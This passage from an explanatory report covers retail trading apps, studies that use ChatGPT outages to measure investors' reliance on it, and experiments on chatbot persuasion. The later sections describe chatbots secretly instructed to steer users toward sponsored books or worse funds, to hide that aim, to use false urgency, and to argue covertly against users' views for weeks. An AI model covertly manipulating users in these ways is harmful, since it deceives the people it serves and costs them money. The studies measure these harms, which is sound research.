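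On 16 May 2017 Yahoo Finance abruptly closed a free service that let people's own software download share prices in bulk. *Tech-Enabled Financial Data Access, Retail Investors, and Gambling-Like Behavior* (Havakhor, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) treats the closure as a natural experiment and uses a difference-in-differences analysis to compare stocks that active retail investors favour with other stocks. Retail trading in the favoured stocks fell by 8.6% to 10.5% within a month. The remaining trades predicted later returns better, which suggests that the trades that disappeared had been worse than average.

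Institutional trading did not change significantly at the time, which makes some other shock to the favoured stocks less likely. But the effects were much smaller and no longer statistically significant over a four-month window, probably because people had found other sources of data. The comparison is also between stocks, so it can't show whether the people who lost the service became richer.

Havakhor and colleagues addressed that gap with a randomised experiment. Participants who got similar access to price data invested more in the stock market and lost more. They also overestimated their investment knowledge, the accuracy of their predictions and their control over the outcome. This is useful evidence because the data were accurate and nobody was promoting a particular stock. People apparently traded worse because more information made them overconfident, a risk that also applies to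 a tool that answers questions only when asked.

### Rankings also change the funds

A ranked list can cost investors money by changing what fund managers do. Hong and colleagues found that after Chinese funds joined the apps, managers of funds already near the top took slightly more risk, which improved their chances of reaching the top of the list. Most of the added risk came from greater exposure to movements in the whole market, which raises expected returns as well as possible losses. Investors could have got the same exposure without paying a manager for it.

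In the year after a fund reached the top of the rankings, its volatility rose and its return per unit of risk fell. Top-ranked funds did not outperform either before or after the apps arrived, so investors had little to gain from chasing them. Hong and colleagues call the evidence on performance weak and inconclusive because it covers only a few years.

### What leverage costs

*Should Retail Investors' Leverage Be Limited?* (Heimer and Simsek, 2017) measures what happened to people's money when a regulator forced them to take less risk. In October 2010 the United States capped leverage for retail currency traders at 50 to 1 on major currencies and 20 to 1 on others, while European brokers could still offer more. The paper compares American traders with similar Europeans before and after the cap, using records from a website that collected its members' trades from close to 50 brokers.

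Trading volume fell by 23%. Before the cap, the fifth of American traders who used the most leverage lost an average of 44% of their money a month. The cap improved their monthly return by 18 percentage points relative to European traders, which removed about 40% of the loss. It made no significant difference to traders who used little leverage.

The improvement came mainly from lower trading costs, not better predictions. A trader pays the gap between the broker's buying and selling prices on the whole position, including the borrowed part. Suppose that gap is 0.02% and a trader stakes $100. With leverage of 100 to 1, she controls $10,000 and pays $2 each time she opens and closes a position. At 50 to 1, she pays $1. If she does this ten times a month, the cap saves her $10 a month, or 10% of her stake, even if her predictions don't improve.

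Heimer and Simsek also found that trading and returns did not change when the regulator announced its plan, nine months before the cap took effect. The two groups did not diverge before the cap, which supports the study's design. The finding also suggests that publicity about the dangers of leverage had little effect by itself.

The 18 points do not apply to a trading app's notifications. The notifications that Arnold and colleagues studied added only about $19 of exposure to a $100 stake, which costs less than half a cent a trade at a gap of 0.02%. Losses like those of the currency traders would become relevant only if an app feature persuaded people to use far more leverage, or to trade leveraged products for the first time.

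### Apps with more features, investors with worse results

Gathergood and colleagues, in a study published by the UK regulator as Occasional Paper 66, also compared investors' results on feature-heavy and plain apps. They defined a large loss as a realised loss of more than 2% of net income, or about £426 over the seven months for the median investor. About 10% of investors on the feature-heavy apps had a large loss, compared with 7% on the plain ones. The table gives the gaps after two kinds of adjustment.

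| Feature-heavy apps compared with plain ones | Adjusted for age, sex and time with the app | Also adjusted for use of contracts for difference and cryptocurrencies |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a large loss | 4.8 points higher | 0.8 points higher |
| Unrealised returns, as a share of income | 4.2 points lower | 1.3 points lower, which could be chance |
| Realised returns, as a share of income | 1.3 points lower | no clear difference |

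The right-hand column is the better guide if people chose the feature-heavy apps in order to trade those products, but it hides some of the harm if the apps' features led them to do so. The data can't show which happened, because only the feature-heavy apps offered the products. Users of the two kinds of app may also have differed in financial knowledge or taste for risk, which the records don't measure. The FCA says the research does not directly link the features to financial losses.

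Harm did not rise steadily with the number of features. Users of apps with two to four features were 1.6 points less likely to have a large loss than users of the plain apps, but their unrealised returns were 12.7 points lower, a wider gap than on the feature-heavy apps. Small portfolios probably explain the lower rate of large losses, since someone with £300 invested can't easily lose £426.

Measuring returns against income also hides poor performance in small accounts. A man who loses 5% of a £20,000 portfolio is down £1,000, while a man with the same salary who loses 20% of £1,500 is down £300. The second man had a much worse return but lost a smaller share of his income. The median portfolio was ten to fifteen times as large on the plain apps as on the feature-heavy ones, so the study may understate how badly users of the feature-heavy apps invested.

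The worst results came from the roughly 0.35% of investors who showed at least five of eight warning signs, such as frequent night trading or investing while in arrears on a debt. Their realised returns, as a share of income, were 32 points lower than those of people who showed none. Some of the signs measure heavy trading, which enlarges both gains and losses, but this group's losses clearly outweighed its gains. A feature that harmed only this group would barely change the average outcome across all customers.

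### From a notification to a cost in cents

No study has measured how notifications affect customers' wealth, but published figures allow a rough estimate. Suppose Robinhood notifies 1,000 customers that a stock they own has moved 5%.

| Step | Figure | Measured or assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who trade within the hour | 10 | Measured: Moss estimates 1% of holders |
| Trades that would not have happened otherwise | 10 | Assumed: the true number is probably lower |
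| Size of each trade | $80 | Assumed, from a measured median account of about $240 and about three holdings per customer |
| Cost of trading | 0.1%, or 8 cents a trade | Assumed |
| Loss from choosing worse trades | $0 | Assumed, in line with Moss's result |
| Total cost | 80 cents | Calculated |

The notification costs each recipient 0.08 cents on average. A customer who received 100 such notifications a year would lose 8 cents, or 0.03% of a $240 account.

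The answer depends almost entirely on the assumption that the extra trades were no worse than others. If all ten were instead purchases that lost 4.7% against the market, as the stocks in the buying rushes did, each trade would lose $3.76. The same 100 notifications would then cost a customer $3.76 a year, or 1.6% of the account, which is 47 times the earlier estimate.

The higher figure is probably far too high for a typical notification. Moss found that most of the extra trades after a price rise were sales, and a customer who sells before a stock falls benefits. Many notifications also concern large companies, for which Barber and colleagues found no later loss. The range shows why counting extra trades can't settle whether customers were harmed. A researcher with account records would learn more by comparing the later value of notified and unnotified customers' portfolios.

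### Do the features bring people into investing?

Any harm has to be weighed against CFA Institute's argument that game-like features bring new people into investing. Its staff write in Kiplinger's *Investment Gamification* that such design can also increase financial literacy, but warn that firms can use it to drive excessive trading. Barber and colleagues found losses, but they think first-time investors are likely to benefit in the long run from being in the market. About half of Robinhood's customers were first-time investors.

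The benefit could be larger than the costs in the example. A customer with $240 gains $9.60 a year if a broad share fund returns 4 percentage points more than a bank account. Suppose an app's features drew some of its customers into investing, but every customer bears the cost of 100 notifications. If those notifications cost each customer 8 cents in total, the gains cover the costs as long as the features drew in at least one customer in 120. If they cost each customer $3.76, the features would have to have drawn in about four in ten.

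None of these studies measures that share. Yelagin's finding that game-like updates did not bring in more retail traders counts against the argument. But an update to an existing app is a poor test of what made people open an account. Gathergood and colleagues report that four British trading apps opened more than a million accounts in the first four months of 2021, nearly twice as many as all other retail platforms combined. Those months included the GameStop frenzy, and the apps were advertising widely and charging no commission, so design may have had little to do with the new accounts.

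The features that keep people trading may be separable from whatever drew them in. Barber and colleagues attribute Robinhood's growth to simplicity and the removal of obstacles such as commissions. A broker could keep both and stop sending notifications about price moves.

The gain also depends on what newcomers buy. In the UK data, 38% of investors on apps that offered contracts for difference and cryptocurrencies held at least 90% of their portfolio in those products. The long-run case for owning shares does not apply to these products. Gathergood and colleagues point out that some of these investors might otherwise have gambled online, where customers lose money much faster. For those people, even a feature-heavy app could be an improvement.

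## What do outages show about reliance on an app or a chatbot?

An outage forces users to manage without a service at a time they didn't choose, so what they stop doing suggests what they had been using it for. Economists studied Robinhood's 2020 outages this way and have since done the same with ChatGPT's, often using the same public records of share trades. Trading fell in both cases. The studies reach different conclusions about who gains from a chatbot, and none of them shows that a chatbot's answer changed anyone's mind.

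### Three days without Robinhood

After the all-day failure on 2 March 2020, Robinhood's share trading stopped for nearly two hours the next morning and for about an hour and a half on 18 June. Barber and colleagues measured what share of all trades in each stock came from retail investors, hour by hour, and estimated how far that share fell during each outage. These are their results for 2 March:

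| Stocks | Usual retail share of trades | Fall during the outage | Fall relative to the usual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All stocks | 12.1% | 0.7 points | 6% |
| 50 most popular on Robinhood | 14.6% | 5.2 points | 36% |
| 50 most likely to attract a buying rush | 17.7% | 4.9 points | 28% |

The fall across all stocks is small because the calculation counts every stock equally, and most stocks had few holders on Robinhood. In the popular stocks, the number of retail trades probably fell by a little more than the 36% drop in their share, because the total also shrinks when retail trades disappear. If 146 of every 1,000 trades normally come from retail investors and the other 854 continue, a drop in the retail share to 9.4% leaves about 88 retail trades, a loss of about 40%.

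Barber and colleagues overstate how strongly the last row shows that Robinhood's customers are especially drawn to attention-grabbing stocks. They picked the 50 stocks with a model that predicted buying rushes from price jumps, news coverage and Google searches, but also from how many Robinhood customers already held each stock. Stocks chosen partly for their following on Robinhood would lose many trades when Robinhood went down, whatever attention they were getting elsewhere.

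They also checked whether unusually heavy trading had caused the outages. Among the 21 trading days around each date, 2 March ranked 12th by volume, 3 March ranked 9th and 18 June ranked last. Heavy trading therefore seems an unlikely cause in June. The March ranks are weaker evidence, because the pandemic hit the markets that month and even a middling day was busy. But if a rush of customers did bring the app down, they would have traded more than usual that day without the outage, so the estimated fall in trading would be too small.

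*Retail Trader Sophistication and Stock Market Quality* (Eaton, Green and colleagues, 2022) compared Robinhood's outages with those at traditional brokers. In stocks popular with retail investors, Robinhood's outages made buying and selling more balanced, made shares easier to trade and reduced price swings. Outages at traditional brokers had the opposite effects. Eaton and colleagues suggest that inexperienced investors crowd into the same trades, while other retail investors help the market run smoothly.

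The contrast also makes it less likely that busy markets explain the results, since outages at Robinhood and at its older rivals should then have had similar effects. But the contrast doesn't isolate the effect of the app's design, because Robinhood's customers were also less experienced than its rivals' customers.

### When ChatGPT goes down

*Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) found that trading in US shares fell significantly during ChatGPT outages. According to Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market*, an article from the researchers' university, the study used eight outages between February and August 2023, lasting from 18 minutes to about four hours. Chong puts the fall at roughly 10% of average volume, while Lee's *Accounting for AI in the stock market*, a later article from the same university, puts it at roughly 6%.

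Trading began to fall about 30 minutes into a ChatGPT outage. A broker outage immediately stops customers from trading, so the delay suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to prepare their decisions, not to place orders. Those who already had the information they needed could still trade. Trading also fell more in companies that had released news just before or during the outage, which suggests that people were using ChatGPT to digest the news.

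A 6% or 10% fall in trading is large for a product that had been public for less than a year. If people who used ChatGPT for investing accounted for a fifth of all trading, they would have had to cut their trading by 30% to produce a 6% fall, or by half to produce a 10% fall. With only eight outages, some of the drop may be due to outages that happened to occur during quiet hours.

*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (Xiaoxue He, 2026) examines retail trading during 21 full ChatGPT outages from 2023 and 2024, which lasted 101 minutes on average. It compares each five-minute interval of an outage with the same time of day on the five previous trading days, for the same stock. For example, ChatGPT failed at 12:41 on Monday 20 March 2023, so the comparison covers the afternoons of the previous week, except Wednesday, when ChatGPT had also failed. Retail trading volume was 5.6% lower during outages.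 The number of retail trades was 6.3% lower, or about four fewer than the usual 65 per stock in each interval.

A placebo test that dated each outage a day early found no statistically significant fall in trading. But its estimates had the same sign as the real ones, and the estimate for the number of trades was close to significance at the 10% level, so trading may already have been slightly low before ChatGPT failed.

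### Does a shared chatbot make investors herd?

Herding is when many investors make the same trades at the same time. He argues that if millions of people ask one model about the same stocks, they will get similar answers, and their mistakes will no longer cancel out. Stock prices did move together less during outages. The strongest common pattern in price movements across the market explained 11.4% of their variation, compared with 17.0% at matched times. Market-wide volatility was 27.5% lower, while company-specific volatility was 12.1% lower.

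These changes seem too large to come from retail investors who traded about 6% less. If retail trades are about 12% of the total, as in Barber and colleagues' 2020 data, a 6% drop removes less than 1% of all trades. Institutions may also have traded less, but then the result is not about retail herding. The sample has 1.56 million observations, but market-wide volatility is the same for every stock at any moment, so only 21 outages provide evidence about it.

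The most direct measure of herding is how one-sided retail trading was, meaning how far purchases outnumbered sales or the reverse. If ChatGPT makes investors herd, trading should have become less one-sided during outages. Instead, it was estimated to become slightly more one-sided, though the rise could be chance. The evidence on trading decisions in He's study comes from the balance between purchases and sales, which fluctuated more during outages.

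A study of cryptocurrency trading shows that outages can coincide with calm markets. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compared automated trading on the Ethereum blockchain during outages at AI companies with trading in the same hours on nearby days, much as He did for shares. One kind of trade is a liquidation, in which a program repays part of a borrower's loan and takes the collateral at a discount, usually after the collateral's price has fallen. During 156 outages, liquidations ran at about a quarter of their usual rate.

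These programs run without consulting a chatbot, and compared with nearby days, the shortfall didn't begin and end with the outages. Wu doesn't explain the shortfall. One remaining possibility is that sharp price falls happened to be rare in those hours. A similar coincidence could make the stock market look calmer without ChatGPT.

### Who gains from access?

Studies by He and by Cheng and colleagues both found that prices swung less during outages and that each trade moved the price less. Cheng and colleagues conclude that fewer well-informed people were trading, because trades based on real information tend to move prices. From the same facts, He draws the opposite conclusion, that there was less noise from investors overreacting together.

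Later prices can help show whether a trade reflected real information or overreaction. The price should stay where the trade moved it if the trade reflected information, and return if it reflected overreaction. Cheng and colleagues found that trading with ChatGPT's help made share prices more informative in the long run. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* also reports that prices took longer to absorb information during outages.

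He found that when ChatGPT was working, prices fell for a few minutes after heavy retail selling and then recovered within about three days, as they would after an overreaction. This pattern was weaker during outages, but the difference was mostly significant only at the 10% level. The results for purchases instead suggest that ChatGPT helped. Stocks that retail investors bought heavily while ChatGPT was working tended to keep rising over the next five days, while those they bought during outages did clearly worse over three days. He gives more weight to the results for sales, because people can only sell what they own and probably think harder about selling.

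The studies also disagree about which investors benefit. Chong reports that trading fell more among institutions than among retail investors, and that Cheng and colleagues therefore see ChatGPT as adding to the institutions' information advantage. Anne Chang, Xi Dong, Xiumin Martin and Changyun Zhou reached a more hopeful conclusion for retail investors. Koziatek (2025), in *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors*, reports that the four researchers used ChatGPT to measure the sentiment in each of 19 years' worth of companies' earnings calls, then checked whether people traded in the direction of that sentiment.

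Short sellers, mostly professionals betting that a price will fall, had traded in line with this sentiment long before ChatGPT existed. Retail investors began to do so almost as soon as it was released, but during ChatGPT outages their trades almost stopped matching the sentiment. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that short sellers' trades matched the sentiment less closely after ChatGPT's release, perhaps because they had moved on to better tools.

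These findings conflict less than they seem to because they measure different things. A fall in volume shows how much a group relied on ChatGPT, not how much money it made by using it. Trades that resemble a professional's may still earn less, for example if the price has already moved by the time a retail investor acts. *Generative AI and Asset Management* finds that hedge funds that adopted generative AI earned abnormal returns 2% to 4% a year higher than those that didn't, while other kinds of fund saw no gain from adopting it. The evidence of financial gains is strongest for hedge funds.

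### Why the service failed

A study that uses outages to measure reliance needs them to be unrelated to what users were about to do. He found the causes of 11 of the 21 outages, including software bugs, database faults and a power failure at a data centre, and none has an obvious link to the stock market. The causes of the other ten are unknown, which is common. Wu's registry covers 5,868 outages at 30 providers of AI and related computing services, and 95% of the AI companies' status reports give no cause. Among the failures with a stated cause, 19% came from too much demand and 20% from changes to the software or its settings.

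These two causes would bias the results in opposite directions. If surprising news sends people to ChatGPT and to their brokers at the same time, and ChatGPT fails under the load, the outage will occur in an hour that would have had more trading than usual. The comparison would then understate the effect of losing ChatGPT. Engineers may also prefer to change software when demand is low. If trading is also slow at those times, the comparison would overstate the effect, because trading would have been lower even without the outage. Comparing the same clock times removes the daily rhythm but doesn't account for some days being busier than others.

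Failures at cloud companies, which rent out computing power, are another problem because they can disable brokers and news sites as well as chatbots. Cheng and colleagues searched news reports to make sure no other service had failed at the same time. Wu adjusted for cloud failures directly, and the main estimate barely changed.

### Rivals and postponed decisions

When one company's chatbot goes down, people can still use others. Suppose investors make 100 trades an hour, and ten of them depend on ChatGPT. If ChatGPT fails and people get answers for six of those trades from Claude or Gemini, only four trades disappear. Those four trades measure what ChatGPT adds when rivals are available, but they understate reliance on chatbots in general. Cheng therefore treats the estimates as a lower bound. He told Lee that large institutions usually have several such tools, so they may rely on AI even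 more than the drop in their trading suggests.

According to LeCompte (2026), in *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?*, Runjing Lu, Yongxin Xu and Luka Vulicevic recorded outages of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini from March 2023 to November 2025 and separated severe failures at one company from failures at several. They examined how share prices respond to news when an outage continues past the market's close. If users switch to another chatbot when one fails, failures at several companies should have larger effects than failures at one. However, simultaneous failures are more likely to share a cause, such as a cloud failure, that affects markets in other ways.

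People may also postpone a decision until the service returns. After Robinhood's outage on 3 March, retail trading rebounded in the first hour, which suggests that some customers had only delayed their trades. Measuring only the outage hours would therefore overstate how many trades the outage prevented.

Wu measured the effect of AI outages by counting how many Ethereum traders released new trading programs each day. The count fell to 67% of normal on the day of an eight-hour outage and was 82% and 66% of normal on the next two days. It rose to 123% on the third day after the outage, although that rise could be chance. The rebound made up about a quarter of the shortfall from the first three days. The total for all four days was about 15% below normal, less than half the 33% drop on the first day.

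Wu also tests whether the people in the data use the service at all. Traders released fewer new programs during outages, so they evidently did use AI to write code. Their existing programs kept running at the normal rate, which on its own might have meant that they had no use for AI. Most outage studies of the stock market lack this check, because public trade records don't identify the person behind a trade.

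### Italy's month without ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and the service stayed blocked there until 28 April, far longer than an outage. Because the ban affected only one country, *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) could estimate what ChatGPT was worth to companies by comparing Italian companies with similar ones elsewhere in Europe. The study grouped the Italian companies by how much of their work ChatGPT could do or speed up. The shares of the more exposed companies lost about 9% over the ban.

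Share prices reflect what investors expect rather than how people used ChatGPT during the ban. The exposed companies' shares did not recover in the two months after the service returned, which would be odd if the fall had reflected only four weeks of lost productivity. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that the ban made investors doubt whether regulators would leave such companies alone in the long run. An outage reveals little about future regulation, so it gives a better measure of reliance despite being much shorter.

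The ban also affected people's work. Analysts based in Italy published fewer forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same companies. The gap between buying and selling prices widened for Italian shares, especially those with few institutional investors. But the ban lasted a month, which gave people time to find ways around it. Bertomeu and colleagues cite a study in which programmers' output in Italy fell but recovered within days, while searches for tools that hide a user's location increased.

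He also cites research by Even-Tov and colleagues on investors' portfolios during the ban. The investors' holdings moved together more and their portfolios became more volatile, but their abnormal returns did not change. This suggests that ChatGPT had been helping people spread their risk, which doesn't fit easily with the idea that it mainly makes investors herd.

### Access and persuasion

Outage studies measure the effect of access, meaning what changes when people can't use a service they would have used at that hour. Persuasion is a different effect, in which an answer leads someone to make a choice they would not otherwise have made.

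Suppose a woman asks ChatGPT to summarise a 7,000-word earnings call, then buys the shares she would have bought after reading it herself. During an outage, she runs out of time and buys nothing. Trading falls, although ChatGPT never persuaded her. A chatbot's answer can also affect which of two shares someone buys without changing the number of trades, and an outage study that only counts trades would not detect that effect.

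The study by Chang and colleagues comes closer to measuring persuasion because it tracks the direction of trades. But the link between retail trades and ChatGPT's sentiment could disappear during an outage without anyone changing their mind. Suppose ten of every 100 retail trades come from people who follow ChatGPT's reading of earnings calls. If those people wait until the service returns, there will be no link in the other 90 trades. Even when ChatGPT is working, someone who buys after a favourable summary may be responding to the company's good results and not to how ChatGPT described them.

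The researchers in these studies could not see what people typed or what ChatGPT replied. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that investors may have used ChatGPT for tasks unrelated to trading, and He lists the lack of conversation and account records among the study's limits.

An outage also can't undo what people have already learned or decided. Wu cites research on customer-support workers who had used an AI assistant for several months and kept their faster pace when it went down, apparently because they had absorbed its methods. Similarly, an investor whom a chatbot persuaded in March to put all their savings into one company would still own the shares during an outage in April, so studying the outage would not reveal the chatbot's effect on that decision.

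## What have experiments shown about chatbots and people's choices?

An experiment can change a chatbot's instructions without shutting it off, as an outage would, so any difference in people's choices comes from what the chatbot writes. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, chatbots instructed to promote a book, a fund or a charity changed many people's choices. But the researchers had arranged those conversations, and the effect was far smaller in the one large study where a chatbot had to wait for its topic to come up.

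### A chatbot that sells books

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to pick a book from a catalogue of 5,495 titles. The software randomly marked one in five of the displayed books as sponsored, so people who ignored the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

One group used an ordinary search page with two sponsored books at the top of every ten results. A second group used a chatbot that showed five books at a time, with the sponsored one first and all five described in neutral catalogue wording. A third group used the same chatbot, but it was instructed to persuade people to choose sponsored books. None of these three groups knew about the sponsorship. Three weeks later, two more groups used a chatbot instructed to persuade them. One group saw a warning and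 "Sponsored" labels, while the other group's chatbot was also instructed to hide its aim.

Participants then chose between keeping their book and taking $1 in cash, and reported whether anything had seemed to steer them. Afterwards the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and offered the $1 again. Each person's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no steering. The table shows the average score.

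| Interface | People | Picked a sponsored book | Change in share keeping the book after the announcement | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books on top | 402 | 22.4% | −1.2 points | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored book first, neutral words | 403 | 26.8% | −3.2 points | 3.6% |
| Chat that persuades | 404 | 61.2% | about −5 points | 17.9% |
| Chat that persuades, with warning and labels | 400 | 55.5% | −5.0 points | 35.1% |
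| Chat that persuades and hides it | 403 | 40.7% | about −5 points | 9.5% |

The first three rows show the effects of position and persuasion separately. Moving from search to a chat that listed the sponsored book first added 4.4 points to the share of people choosing a sponsored book, which could be chance. Persuasion added another 34.4 points. If persuasion put nobody off the sponsored book, it changed the choice of nearly half of the people who would otherwise have picked an unsponsored one (34.4 out of 73.2).

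Position mattered much more in the newspaper's ranking of funds, but the newspaper did not list the eleventh fund, while these participants could see the unsponsored books beside the sponsored one.

The chatbots promoted sponsored books partly by criticizing the alternatives. In the third group, they wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one, and often attached caveats to the unsponsored ones. Conversations with more of these caveats ended in a sponsored choice more often, but this is only a correlation because the models adapted their tactics to each conversation.

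Between 30% and 39% of each group kept their book, with no clear difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the persuaded participants genuinely wanted what they had picked, but the test is weak. About two thirds of people preferred $1 to a book that cost $7.40 on average, so most had little use for any of the books. With 400 people in a group, the test would usually miss a true difference of five percentage points. The sponsored books were also picked at random from titles that matched the person's request, so steering people towards them did little harm. A real sponsor might pay to promote something worse or more expensive.

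The second choice shows some regret. Roughly a third of participants had kept their book, so a fall of five percentage points means about one in seven of those who had kept it changed their minds. But the fall was just as large among people who had seen the warning and the labels, and they had the least to learn from the announcement, so part of it may be a reaction to hearing that the study was about manipulation.

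Only 22% of the people in the third group noticed any steering. The share of sponsored choices was 5.7 points lower with labels. This difference could be chance, but the margin of error also includes a reduction of about 12 points. The groups being compared were also recruited three weeks apart. Labels may help somewhat, though more than half of the people who saw them still chose a sponsored book.

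The experiment required everyone to pick a book, so it can't show whether a persuasive chatbot makes people buy more. It also can't show whether they would trust the chatbot again after a disappointing purchase.

### Steering through questions

A shopping assistant can also influence a choice through the questions it asks before recommending anything. In *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026), simulated shoppers with fixed preferences chose between two products. One language model asked a single question, and a separate model that had no information about any sponsor made the recommendation.

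Suppose the sponsored headphones are more comfortable, the rival pair sounds better, and both have equally good batteries. The assistant asks which matters more, comfort or battery life. A shopper who cares most about sound, then comfort, then batteries will truthfully answer "comfort", and the assistant will recommend the sponsored pair. Every statement in the conversation is true, and the recommendation follows from the answer.

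In 40 test cases, a question of this kind raised the share of sponsored recommendations from 40% to 70%. It left the simulated shopper worse off in 12 cases and better off in none. A milder instruction, in which the model was told that the platform would benefit from one product but was asked to stay helpful, changed no recommendations. The test had no human participants, and all 40 cases followed one template. The test shows that steering by questions can work and that checking the final recommendation for bias would miss it. It does not show that any shop does this.

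### Advice about money

In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), participants invested a regular sum in one of two funds. Both funds tracked the same invented index but charged different fees, so one could be objectively worse for a given sum. Suppose fund A charges $1 per purchase and takes 4% of the final value, while fund B charges $4 and takes 1%. If the index doesn't move, a $200 purchase is worth 199 × 0.96 = $191.04 in A and 196 × 0.99 = $194.04 in B. Any change in the index raises or lowers both amounts by the same percentage, so B is better whatever the market does. For a $50 purchase, A is better, with $47.04 against $45.54.

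The chatbot promoted a randomly chosen fund. Compared with people who got no advice, the share choosing the better fund was 23.6 percentage points higher when the chatbot promoted that fund and 29.3 points lower when it promoted the worse one. People evidently could not tell good advice from bad.

If the chatbot promoted each fund equally often, these effects would nearly cancel out, averaging about −3 points. A study that compared people with and without the chatbot but did not record which fund it promoted would find almost no effect.

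The chatbot influenced participants just as much when they learned that it came from their bank, which had a financial interest in their decision. Human advisers who earned a commission also swayed people, but less than the bank's chatbot did. The difference was 9.9 points when promoting the better fund and 13.6 points when promoting the worse one. Most of these advisers were laypeople. In an exploratory comparison with financial professionals, the chatbot's advantage was smaller but did not disappear.

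*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025), a field experiment with a large German savings bank, found that customers followed investment advice more closely when a banker had the final say than when it came from an AI alone, especially for risky loans. Customers visiting a branch received money to invest in personal loans, made a first decision, and then saw the advice. Labelling the advice as the banker's own, without mentioning AI, made no significant difference. A further online experiment suggested that a human's involvement reassured people emotionally rather than convincing them that the advice was better. The customers in the branch received a finished recommendation, whereas Greubel and colleagues' chatbot argued its case in conversation, so the ability to argue may be a large part of a chatbot's advantage.

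People also follow AI advice only partly. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 400 South Korean employees with workplace pensions divided a hypothetical balance among eleven products, with a bonus that depended on performance. Each then saw one of two recommendations and could revise their allocation. Two OpenAI models had produced the recommendations from the same information, but GPT-4 Turbo's portfolio was aggressive and GPT-4o's was conservative.

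About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried over into people's final portfolios. If one recommendation put 60% into risky products and the other 20%, two otherwise similar groups would end up with risky shares about 15 percentage points apart. Four in five people revised their portfolios, and those who did typically moved about halfway to the recommendation. The advice changed how much risk people took but made no detectable difference to their expected return per unit of risk. Everyone received AI advice, so the experiment compares the effects of two recommendations and doesn't measure the effect of consulting an AI.

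*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) reports experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, using tasks on finance, health and public policy. In the finance task, people divided a hypothetical $1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one. Some then talked to a chatbot that favoured one fund, while the control group read equally one-sided cards. More people switched to the promoted side after the chat than after the cards, so the conversation had an effect beyond that of the arguments themselves.

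People who had talked to the chatbot were also more likely to stake a real bonus on their chosen portfolio. Staking measures confidence in the plan, not which fund the money went into, so it is weaker evidence of steering than it seems. Telling the chatbot to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency, strengthened the views of people who already leaned its way, but did not change more minds or lead more people to stake money. Effect sizes differed between countries, most of all between India and the other two.

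A chatbot can influence people's financial beliefs even without instructions to do so. In Ross, So and Lo's *Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (2026), chatbots instructed to correct a financial misconception lowered people's belief in it by about 49 points more than an unrelated task did, on a scale from −100 to 100. In another of their studies, the effect of such corrections was still detectable ten days later. A chatbot that only discussed the misconception did not change belief on average, but the misconception grew noticeably stronger in 28% of people, compared with 11% after the unrelated task. The model's replies sometimes agreed with the misconceptions. The researchers measured stated beliefs and did not track what people then did with their money.

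None of these five studies tested advice on taking out a loan, where choosing a costly product could do more harm than choosing a slightly worse index fund.

### Opinions and donations

Chatbots are also more persuasive than skilled people, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated a policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The AI moved their ratings about 13 points further than a chat about a neutral topic did. Elite competitive debaters, who had prepared for three weeks and could win cash prizes, moved them 8.3 points. In a later experiment, professional canvassers moved them 6.9 points.

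The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Persuaders who made more factual claims also changed more minds, and inaccurate claims were about as closely linked to persuasion as accurate ones. In financial advice, many wrong but plausible figures could therefore be as convincing as correct ones.

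To test real behaviour, Hackenburg and colleagues gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. People who had talked to the AI gave 21 pence more than a control group who had chatted about something else. Those who had talked to canvassers from a firm with years of experience raising money for the charity gave 7 pence more than the control group.

The money was real, but it was a small windfall, and the effects faded. About four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. In the opinion experiments, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people surveyed again five to ten months later. A short-lived effect is enough to change a one-off purchase, but people who can revise a pension plan every year have time to return to their original preference.

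In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a donation with an AI adviser, discussed it with another person, or had no discussion. They rated the AI as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the groups. One possible explanation is that an adviser with no target encourages some people to give more and others to give less, so the average does not change. The result is also a reason not to use people's ratings of a chatbot as a measure of its influence.

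### Eight weeks of covert argument

Participants in all these experiments talked about the subject the researchers were studying. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instead let people talk about whatever they liked. They built a general-purpose assistant, paid registered voters to use it for four weeks, and then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For eight weeks, one group's assistant had secret instructions to argue against the person's own view on universal basic income (a regular payment from the state to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified assistant, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

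Eight weeks of covert argument shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the open conversation shifted it by 0.36 standard deviations. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by 1 percentage point with the covert argument, which could be chance, and by 21 points with the open conversation.

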